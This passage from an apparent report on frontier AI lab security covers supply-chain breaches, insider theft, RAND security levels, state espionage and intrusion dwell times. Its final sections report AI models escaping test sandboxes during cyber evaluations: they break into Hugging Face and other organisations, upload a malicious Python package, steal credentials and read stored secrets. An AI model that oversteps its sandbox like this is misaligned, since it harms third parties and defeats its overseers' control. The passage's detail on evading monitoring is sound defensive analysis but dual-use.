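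Anthropic would also have had trouble spotting such a person. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons on all this traffic, about 133 million exchanges. It also switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic had kept the conversations and later searched them with another model. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is decent evidence against misuse for biological weapons, but the search wasn't meant to find out whether any of the 50,000 had taken the job to learn about unreleased models.

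Anthropic wrote that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, in February, had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Few companies admit this much voluntarily, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other labs that hire contractors on a similar scale may well have the same gaps.

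### Mercor and the package behind it

Mercor, which recruits people to produce training data and feedback for AI developers, was itself breached through a supplier's software. The software, LiteLLM, is a free program that lets other programs send requests to many companies' models in the same format. TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack, had compromised it. A different group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to get into Mercor, which it had deliberately targeted, according to Tom's Hardware. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data.

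The chain to Anthropic therefore ran from LiteLLM through Mercor to the Discord group. The three groups involved do not seem to have worked together, but the later ones used what earlier ones had left exposed. Anthropic had no contract with LiteLLM's maintainers that would have let it require better security.

Much of the stolen material concerned Mercor's workers. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by 23 April. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the suits' claims, which it calls speculative, and says it acted quickly to remedy the breach.

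If the plaintiffs are right about the screenshots, the images could matter to the labs as well as to the workers. A person who rates answers for a lab has the lab's instructions on the screen, and perhaps an unreleased model. Those instructions describe what the lab wants its models to learn and how it judges success, which is close to an algorithmic secret. Meta paused its work with Mercor and began an investigation. It is not publicly known whether Lapsus$ obtained any such material, or which labs it belonged to. Mercor's customers may not know either, since the evidence is on Mercor's systems and they depend on Mercor's investigators to interpret it.

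LiteLLM suffered another attack in October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a mistake in May, when someone at the company put a master key in a public repository. The company noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October an unidentified attacker used the key to get into an internal tool that LiteLLM uses to run AI agents. From there the attacker took an access token that gave control of all the project's code repositories. On 21 October the project's own release system published a version containing malware that collects credentials.

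That version was available from the main public library of Python packages for about two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but this doesn't show how many victims there were, since automated systems may download the same package many times. The count also doesn't show whose computers downloaded it. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use, so a company that took a day to learn of the tampered version was too late to cancel its keys before somebody tried them.

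The attacker evidently wanted access to models, perhaps only to run them at someone else's expense. Any login stolen from a lab's programmer would have been in the same collection of stolen logins. Outsiders can't tell how carefully the attacker searched it.

### Mixpanel

OpenAI's breach of November 2025 involved Mixpanel, an analytics supplier that had no role in building AI. Mixpanel recorded how people used the website where programmers manage their OpenAI accounts. Attackers got into Mixpanel after a campaign of fraudulent text messages to its staff, and exported customer data. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November, according to OpenAI's notice. It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

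The data covered users of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. It included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said the attackers had obtained no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

A list of people who manage OpenAI accounts at other companies is useful for phishing, because an attacker can send each of them a convincing message about an account they really have. The data would not help anyone build a model. OpenAI could not examine Mixpanel's systems itself, which is a general difficulty with suppliers, so it had to wait for Mixpanel to work out what had been taken. OpenAI received the data 16 days after Mixpanel discovered the breach, and then announced the breach promptly.

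### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case at a leading lab is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI computing centres. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means taking trade secrets while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, in this case China's. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to ten.

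The verdict establishes that Ding took the secrets and meant them to benefit China. The details of how he took them and how Google found out come mainly from the indictment, so they are the prosecution's account.

Ding copied more than 1,000 files, thousands of pages in all, over about a year starting in May 2022. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, the software those chips use to communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. In the terms used earlier, these were algorithmic secrets and hardware designs, and the charges did not concern model weights.

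Ding pasted text from Google's internal documents into the Notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the indictment, this helped Ding avoid immediate detection. Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and Ding later founded a company in China. Ding did not tell Google about the offer or the company. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance of a Google office in the United States, which made it look as if Ding was at work.

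On 2 December 2023, about 19 months after the copying began, Ding uploaded more files from China, and Google noticed the upload. Ding told a company investigator that the files were meant as evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement that no copies remained. Ding did not mention the earlier uploads, which Google had not yet discovered. Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned.

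At the end of December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. Google cut off Ding's access, checked the office's security footage and searched Ding's past network activity, and only then found the year's worth of uploads. The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024.

Google recorded the theft as it happened, but nobody looked at the records until Ding drew attention to himself, and even then the investigator accepted the first explanation. A more careful thief, who stopped in the spring of 2023 and stayed away from investor conferences, might never have given Google a reason to search. Google is one of the most experienced security organisations in the world, so a younger lab would probably not have done much better in 2022.

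### xAI's suit against a former engineer

In August 2025 xAI sued an engineer who had worked on its model Grok and had accepted a job at OpenAI. The complaint alleges that in July, shortly before resigning, the engineer copied confidential files from a company laptop to personal storage, then deleted logs and renamed files to hide it. xAI says the engineer sold about $7 million of company stock around the same time. It also says that it discovered the copying in August while reviewing its security logs, and that the engineer admitted it at a meeting with lawyers present.

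These are xAI's claims in a civil suit. In early September 2025 a judge temporarily barred the engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI. To issue such an order, the judge had to think xAI's case was strong enough to justify protection while the suit proceeds. The order doesn't establish what happened or show that OpenAI received any of the files.

If xAI's account is accurate, its monitoring caught the copying in weeks, while Google's took a year and a half. But the engineer was leaving for a direct competitor, which is when a company is most likely to check an employee's logs. A company wouldn't have that reason to check the logs of an employee who copied the same files and stayed.

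### Insiders nobody caught

Ding and the xAI engineer both allegedly moved files from a work computer to a personal account. Insider theft of this kind reaches court because it leaves records. An employee who photographs a screen with a private phone, or remembers how a training method works and explains it in conversation, leaves no such records. Many algorithmic secrets fit into a few sentences, so a sensible spy on a lab's staff would have little reason to upload a thousand files.

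Model weights are harder for an insider to take than knowledge of how a model was trained. According to a commentary on the blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its weights and limits how much data can leave its network, but excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers these defences are meant to stop. The data limit can slow the copying of several terabytes, but it doesn't prevent a researcher from sharing what they remember about why a training run went well.

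These two cases, one of them unproved, are too few to show how many insiders have gone uncaught, and prosecutors and companies choose which cases to bring. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, since a lawsuit would reveal to competitors and customers that its secrets got out. Still, the cases give some idea of a thief's chances. Ding was not especially careful and copied for a year on a company laptop, yet he came within days of leaving the country for good. If others have tried something similar at leading labs, some were probably at least as careful.

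## Whether state hackers could get in, and whether they have tried

A state-backed group can use all the routes through suppliers, contractors and employees that criminals use. It also has the resources to do things most criminals can't, such as use a series of zero-days, prepare for years, or have an agent take a job at the target. RAND's five security levels are the usual measure of which of these attacks a lab could withstand.

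### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers sorted attacks into five classes according to the people, time and money behind them. For each class, they listed the defences a lab would need to stop most such attacks on its model weights.

| Level | Attacks it should mostly stop | Rough size of such an attack | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | Password rules, prompt software updates, antivirus software |
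| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted weights kept on servers, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | A few closely monitored copies of the weights, fewer people with access, a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated machines for the weights, strict vetting of suppliers |
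| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, purpose-built hardware |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for defending against spying, because SL4 is the first level at which a lab could expect to stop a routine operation by a competent foreign intelligence service. If a government made stealing the lab's model a national priority, the lab would need SL5.

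The levels rate only the protection of weights. A lab could meet SL4 while its researchers discussed training methods on an ordinary chat system, much as OpenAI's staff did on the forum that a hacker broke into in 2023.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. Reuters could not independently verify the story, according to its report in Daily Sabah. It is hard to judge how thorough the assessments were, because accounts of the story omit who carried them out and with what access.

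One critic who has studied both companies' security, former White House National Security Council official Brianna Rosen, spoke on the record. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Rosen as saying the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state like China. Rosen is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to 世界新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of the story. The think tank has some interest in the subject getting attention, but Rosen's judgement is close to what Anthropic had already published about itself.

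Rosen also said the labs have not fixed the problem because doing so would slow their work on adjusting and improving models, at a real economic cost. They would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains much more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive material. A lab that did this alone would fall behind its competitors. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and its own security expertise with the companies.

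Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, put more of the responsibility on the companies. She said they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to" do so. The two views are reasonably compatible, because if better security puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, a rule that binds all the companies reduces that disadvantage.

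Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply. Anthropic agreed that defence against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and called it a national security matter for both government and industry. According to ProtoThema, OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. OpenAI did not specify in that reply which attackers those layers would stop.

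An Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers, according to *חשש בארה"ב*, an account by the Israeli news site ynet. These measures may help, but a delay of a few weeks is short compared with the year that RAND's SL4 attackers have to prepare.

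### What Anthropic's defences cover

Anthropic has published more than a one-line reply. Its own scale of safeguards has a tier called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is easily confused with RAND's SL3. In an appendix to its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic says that ASL-3 aims to protect weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It then lists the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out:

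- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or a recruited insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build attacks on zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, meaning those with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or the right to request temporary access

Defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states, Anthropic wrote, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

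The exclusion of insiders may partly explain the "just below SL3" rating. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company could fully meet its own ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

The February appendix lists ten controls, several of which would hinder a thief trying to use an employee's login. A fake login page doesn't work well, because employees sign in with a physical key that responds only to the real site. If the thief steals a working session instead, Anthropic's systems reject requests on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. A second employee has to approve access to the weights. If the thief gets past these controls, others block writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter and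 limit how fast data can leave.

If a model's weights took up two terabytes and a thief could send out one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm, stealing the weights would take about 23 days. Each day would give the monitoring team another chance to notice. A 20-page description of a training method might take up a tenth of a megabyte, which the thief could send at the same rate in a tenth of a second.

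The same list helps explain why Anthropic excludes states. Several controls check that a request comes from an approved device in an approved place. A state-backed group with enough zero-days could take over an approved device, and requests sent from it would pass those checks. An insider already has the device, the location and the login. The remaining obstacles would be the second employee, the speed limit and the staff who watch the logs.

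The August report kept the same limits. According to the rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic added that no leading developer meets the higher bar. It also expects the problem to get harder, because it keeps adding computing sites at providers whose security varies and because attackers benefit from better AI models faster than defences improve. As Anthropic gets better at preventing other kinds of abuse, through tighter customer checks and defences against distillation, stealing the weights could also become relatively more attractive.

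The August report also has ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and did not identify which six. It is reasonable to hide this from attackers, but it means readers know the controls' names without knowing which ones have known weaknesses.

### The dispute over people at partner companies

Anthropic's models also run on other companies' cloud services, so some people outside Anthropic have some physical or technical access to machines that hold its weights. In an online exchange, a critic argued that this meant Anthropic did not meet its own standard. The critic estimated that hundreds of people at partner companies, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights. If Anthropic counted them all as "sophisticated insiders", the critic argued, it had excluded them from its promise, and few readers of its policy would notice.

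Someone replying from Anthropic's side disputed this. They had the impression that the promise did cover partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. The writer added that others at the company were responsible for the decision, and that the writer did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. They also said a theft by somebody outside the standard's scope would still count as a security incident. The critic accepted this last point but still doubted that Anthropic was well protected against partners' staff and executives.

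Outsiders can't settle this, because it depends on how many people at the partner companies have what kind of access. The February report's definition of a sophisticated insider somewhat supports the critic, because it refers to access to *systems that process* weights. Read literally, that could include a cloud engineer who has no permission to open the weights themselves. Anthropic has also dropped the detailed list of required controls that earlier versions of its policy contained, calling such lists overly rigid. That may be sensible for engineers, but an outsider can check a list more easily than a general aim such as protection against "most attackers".

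### Why a low rating is not evidence of a theft

The ratings, Anthropic's reports and the critics' arguments all concern what an attacker could do. The chance of a theft is roughly the chance that a state makes a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. A rating of SL3 means that the chance of success is uncomfortably high for a capable state, but it provides almost no information about how likely a state is to try.

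Cost is unlikely to hold a large state back. An SL4 operation costs up to $10 million on RAND's scale, far less than training a leading model. But a state may have cheaper ways to get most of what it wants, such as hiring a lab's former employees, reading published research or distilling a model through the lab's public service. It may also prefer to save its best zero-days for military targets, since a victim that discovers an attack can have the flaws fixed.

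The rating also describes late 2026, after both companies had spent years improving their security. The earlier period matters most, and their level in 2023 was presumably lower. A lab that reached SL4 next year would be better protected from then on, but it could not recover anything somebody had already copied.

Evidence of attempts therefore has to come from somewhere else, mostly from security companies and from the labs themselves.

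### The phishing emails of 2024

The clearest known attempt by suspected state-backed hackers on a leading lab's staff was a fairly crude one in 2024. In May of that year, the security company Proofpoint reported that somebody had sent malicious emails to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. The sender claimed to need help with an AI tool and attached a file that installed SugarGh0st, malware that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Other researchers had already linked the malware to Chinese-speaking hackers. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI.

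In October 2024 OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had sent emails carrying the SugarGh0st malware to OpenAI employees' work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support. OpenAI said its defences had blocked the messages before they reached the work accounts. Proofpoint had used nearly the same name for the group in its own report, so the two reports very probably describe one campaign, with OpenAI as the organisation Proofpoint didn't name.

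This is good evidence of interest, because a group that wanted passwords in general would not have chosen so few people at one AI organisation. It is weaker evidence about what a state can do, because emails with malicious attachments are among the first things a company learns to block. Outsiders also helped OpenAI identify the targets. The case became public because the attack failed, which gave OpenAI a success to report. A more careful operation against the same people might not have been reported.

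### What Google saw in 2026

Google is well placed to notice such attempts because it builds leading models, runs email and cloud services that both hackers and their targets use, and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. In a threat report of 12 February 2026, Google said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" actors, the security industry's term for skilled and usually state-backed groups. The attempts it saw to copy its models came from private companies and researchers, who used distillation.

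Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published seven months later on 8 September, covered the second quarter of the year and had a different emphasis. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google found attackers ranging from state-backed spies to extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models. They targeted both AI labs and organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare.

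The February and September statements are about different things, so they do not show that states began to attack the labs between those months. The February statement concerned direct attacks on models and AI products. An intruder who reads a researcher's email does not attack a model, so Google could have known of many such intrusions and still written the same sentence.

The September examples are also weak evidence about state attacks on leading labs. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes two of the thefts, in which the intruders were after money. In one, they broke into a healthcare organisation, took drug research, AI research data and its own AI models, then demanded a ransom. In the other, they broke into a company that generates media with AI and took source code, prompts and scripts for its models, which they used for extortion. Both cases show that outsiders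 can steal AI models from companies, but not that they can steal the most capable ones.

Google's example of state espionage against AI research was a group it calls UNC6508. The group's longest documented break-in began in 2023, and Google had discovered the group by late 2025, before publishing the February statement. The case adds a good deal to public knowledge of state interest in AI research, but it does not show that this interest began in 2026.

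State-backed hackers could also buy logins from criminals. Infosecurity Magazine reports that UNC6780, a criminal group, collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. ITmedia attributes the group's malware, Dustmaker, to TeamPCP, so UNC6780 is evidently Google's name for TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack. If a state-backed group used such logins, the victim might treat the whole incident as ordinary crime.

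### UNC6508

On 15 June 2026, Google published its account of UNC6508, *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026). It attributes the campaign to a China-linked espionage group. The known victims were medical and research organisations in the United States and Canada: hospitals and other clinical providers, academic centres, military health institutions, professional associations and health regulators. Together they employ thousands of people and have research budgets in the billions of dollars. Google did not name them, but the types of victim it listed do not include AI labs.

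The group got in through REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to run surveys and databases. Google traced one break-in, at a medical research institution, from start to finish.

1. In September 2023 the group took over the institution's REDCap server. Google could not confirm how. REDCap lets administrators keep old versions running beside the current one, and the group had looked for such versions at several organisations.
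2. Three months later it installed malware that Google calls INFINITERED, which hid inside REDCap's own files. When administrators upgraded the program, the malware copied itself into the new version, so an upgrade that should have closed old flaws left the intruder in place.
3. For more than a year the malware recorded the usernames and passwords of people who logged in. It encrypted them and stored them in one of REDCap's ordinary database tables until the group collected them.
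4. Some of those passwords also worked elsewhere in the institution. With them the group got into an administrator's account.
5. From that account it created an email rule. Companies use such rules to find messages that break their policies, but this one sent a hidden copy of every matching message to a Gmail account that the group controlled.

Activity continued until November 2025, 26 months after the first access. The last step needed no malware on anyone's computer, and the people whose email the group copied would have seen nothing unusual. The group logged in from internet addresses inside the United States, including that of a hijacked home router, so its visits looked like domestic traffic.

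The search terms in the email rule show what the group wanted. They covered national security policy, military operations in the Indo-Pacific, AI, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and medical research, and included work email addresses and phone numbers of people in these fields. The rule's name, "Patroit", is apparently a misspelling of "Patriot", and several search terms are also misspelled, which suggests that somebody maintained the list by hand. One term was "Chikungunya", a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province from July 2025. If the outbreak prompted the entry, somebody was still updating the list nearly two years after the break-in.

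AI was one subject among many. Patrick Whitsell, one of the Google engineers who wrote the account, described the group's aims to Cybersecurity Dive and gave autonomous defence and uncrewed vehicles as examples of advanced technology. These are military uses of AI, and a spy who wants them may not care how OpenAI trains a chatbot. In September, however, Google said the group specifically targeted proprietary AI research. The group also seems to know how to use AI. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects the group of installing freely downloadable models inside cloud systems it had broken into and running them on the victims' computers. This would have saved the group the cost of computing power and kept its questions away from companies that monitor their models' users.

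A lab could lose information in such a campaign without anyone entering its systems. The rule copied matching emails that the institution's staff sent or received. If a researcher at a leading lab emailed a colleague at a compromised university about unpublished work, the group could have read both sides of the conversation, and the lab's security team could not have detected the copying. Google has not reported that this happened.

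Whitsell said in CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected* that the known victims "likely represent only a fraction of a larger campaign", judging by the breadth of the search terms and the group's ability to stay hidden. Google was still investigating several unconfirmed cases, and the group remained active. Google had some evidence of a large organisation with several teams, though it had not confirmed this.

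Whitsell's estimate is an inference, not a count, and a security company has some reason to present a threat as large. But the reasoning is sound, though limited. Google found victims by looking for one piece of malware on one kind of medical server, REDCap, which leading AI labs have little reason to run. If the same group had broken into a lab by another route, that search would not have found the breach.

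### No confirmed theft by a state

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that state-backed hackers stole weights or algorithmic secrets from a leading AI lab. ynet points out that the Financial Times story about the ratings contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. Linwei Ding stole Google's secrets intending to benefit China, but he was an employee, and the verdict does not establish that a Chinese agency sent him. The Russian group that broke into Microsoft's email was state-backed, but it was apparently looking for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

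The closest thing to a report of such a theft comes from Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, who published a study of AI data centres in April 2025. For the study, they visited one data centre with former members of US special forces who specialise in cyber-espionage. National security officials and data-centre operators told them of an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which the attacker stole intellectual property, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. They also heard of an attack on a component at a similar site that would have shut the facility for months if it had worked.

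The brothers concluded that all of today's leading AI data centres are vulnerable to Chinese espionage, partly because many critical components come mostly or only from China, which makes the supplier checks that Rosen recommends hard to carry out. But their account of the theft is second-hand, and their firm advises on such risks and so has a professional interest in them. TIME's article doesn't name the company or the attacker, or specify what the thieves took. "Intellectual property" could mean a model's weights or the design of a cooling system. If the story is accurate, a top US technology company has had an AI-related theft and hasn't publicly acknowledged it in any form that outsiders can match to this account.

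## How long intruders go unnoticed, and who finds them

UNC6508 was active inside one medical research institution for 26 months. Google found Linwei Ding's copying about 19 months after it began, and Microsoft took six or seven weeks to notice the Russian group in its email. These times differ partly because some intruders were more careful and the victims monitored different things.

### How an intrusion comes to light

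Computers keep logs of who logged in, from where, and which files and programs they opened. Most large companies also install monitoring software on laptops and servers. This software can detect threats that other victims have already reported, such as a piece of malware, and flag behaviour that is unusual for an account or machine, such as a login from a new country or a server that suddenly sends out a lot of data. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs the consulting arm of Google's Mandiant, recommends relying more on detecting unusual behaviour, because attackers now change their tools and internet addresses too quickly for lists of known ones to keep up.

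In a company of several thousand people, someone is always doing something unusual, so most alerts are false alarms. A person, or increasingly an AI model, has to decide which alerts matter, and may dismiss one about a real intrusion.

The victim may also learn of an intrusion from an outsider, such as a police force, security company, supplier or customer that comes across stolen data or strange traffic.

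According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), groups that stay in a network for more than a year often prefer stolen logins and the administration tools already on the system to their own malware. Their activity then looks like routine administration in the logs, which makes it harder to notice. These groups also operate from equipment that can't run the usual monitoring software, such as the routers and remote-access devices at the edge of a company's network. From there, an intruder can copy passing traffic, including unencrypted passwords, without accessing an employee's laptop.

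Some intruders delete logs or change the dates on files. Even if they don't, the evidence may be gone by the time anyone looks, because companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. If an intruder has been inside for 393 days, those logs cover less than a quarter of that time and don't show how the intruder got in or any data taken in the first ten months. A lab that discovers an old intrusion and reports "no evidence" of theft may therefore be relying on only the last three months of logs.

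### Two weeks for criminals, months for spies

Mandiant's latest figures come from more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations in 2025. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In 52 per cent of cases the victim found the first evidence itself. An outsider told the victim in 34 per cent, and the attacker did so in the remaining 14 per cent.

Attackers who announce themselves help keep the median time to detection short. In ransomware cases, where criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, victims first learned of the breach from the attacker 44 per cent of the time.

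Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired for remote jobs under false identities. That method could suit an attacker interested in a lab like Anthropic, which left its vendors to vet some 50,000 contractors.

The longest intrusions Mandiant describes involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that suspected Chinese state-backed hackers install on network equipment so they can return at will. Those intrusions lasted a mean of 393 days. A few very long cases can raise a mean, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the medians.

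Outsiders seem to have discovered an even larger share of the known incidents at AI companies than Mandiant's 34 per cent would suggest. Wiz found DeepSeek's open database, two outside researchers found Anthropic's unpublished files, and someone on X pointed out the exposed Claude Code source. An outside tip revealed the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI learned of the break-in to its Monorepo from Hacktron AI, which had carried it out. Microsoft and Hugging Face caught intruders themselves, and Google eventually caught Ding. This list probably exaggerates the outsiders' share, because outsiders tend to publicise what they find, while a lab that catches an intruder itself can keep the incident quiet.

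### Why the real times are longer

Dwell-time figures include only the intrusions that somebody found, so they can leave out some of the longest stays. Suppose ten intruders break into ten companies. Five are criminals, whom the victims discover after 3, 6, 10, 14 and 21 days. The other five are spies. One victim finds its spy after 400 days, and the other four never find theirs. An investigator who sees only the six discovered cases will report a median dwell time of 12 days. If the four undiscovered spies also stay for more than 400 days, the median for all ten is about 210 days.

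Mandiant's sample is narrower still, since it presumably consists mostly of organisations that found something and then called in investigators.

The same bias can make an improvement look like a decline. If companies search harder and find intrusions that began years ago, the median rises even though defenders have got better. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and North Korean workers, and Kutscher thinks it probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024. Either more spying or more success in finding spies could explain that increase, and the figures don't show which.

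CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that the BRICKSTORM campaign went back at least three years and had affected dozens of organisations, counting only what had come to light in the previous four months. These intrusions would have been missing from any average dwell time for most of those three years. Google expected companies to go on finding traces for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. If so, an intrusion that began in 2023 could be found in 2027, after four years, and the average of 393 days would prove too low.

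The 52 per cent is the share of known intrusions that the victim noticed first. The share of *all* compromises that victims detect could be much lower, and investigators cannot work it out from the cases that reach them. They would need a list of break-ins from the attackers' side to check how many of the victims had noticed.

### An accidental test in 2026

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during security tests. The labs had records of what their models did, so they could identify victims who had not noticed the break-ins.

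Hugging Face did notice the break-in by OpenAI's models, which were inside its systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and it found the break-in by connecting several separate signals. It stopped the intrusion, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events and published its account on 16 July, still without knowing whose system had attacked it. The weekend may have slowed the company down. Among other improvements, it has since made sure that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

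OpenAI took longer to notice, although the models were its own.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity; staff on call decided the test could continue |
| 11–13 July | Its models were inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI didn't know |
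| 17 July | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity |
| 20 July | It found evidence that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | It told the public |

Axios (2026) reported the two early warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Forlini (2026) gave the July dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Both drew on OpenAI's August technical report, in which the company conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The monitoring worked in June, but the alert it raised was misjudged.

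Accounts differ on how OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Paganini (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI realised what had happened only after Hugging Face had published its post and somebody had alerted the FBI. OpenAI replied that the Reuters story had "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI made the link only when it contacted Hugging Face about login details it had found in its own investigation.

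These versions are mostly compatible. OpenAI's staff probably found the evidence in their own logs, about a week after the break-in and several days after Hugging Face had announced it. The alert on 19 July may have concerned a different intrusion. That day, according to Axios, OpenAI's models got into part of the company's own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An alert about unusual account activity fits that intrusion better than the Hugging Face break-in, which had ended six days earlier. If that is right, OpenAI caught the later intrusion on the day it happened, and found the earlier one because it was already investigating.

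As far as anyone knows, the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't notice, and neither did Anthropic until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to audit its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that began on 23 July and had found the three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. When it published its post three days later, it had reached two of the three, and neither had detected anything. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, a report from the US broadcaster NPR, states that none of the three had known.

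One of the victims was a security company whose scanner installed a malicious package that a model had uploaded to the main public library of Python software. The library's security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 machines had run it. The model went on to use login details stolen from the security company to get further into the company's systems. Apparently nobody traced the removed package to the break-in that followed.

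Anthropic had better evidence than almost any victim gets, since the transcripts recorded the models' actions and much of their written reasoning. But the company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

The July review missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's staff found it in August, in a set of transcripts the review had skipped, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had a written record of it. Anthropic (2026) then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

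### How much the test can prove

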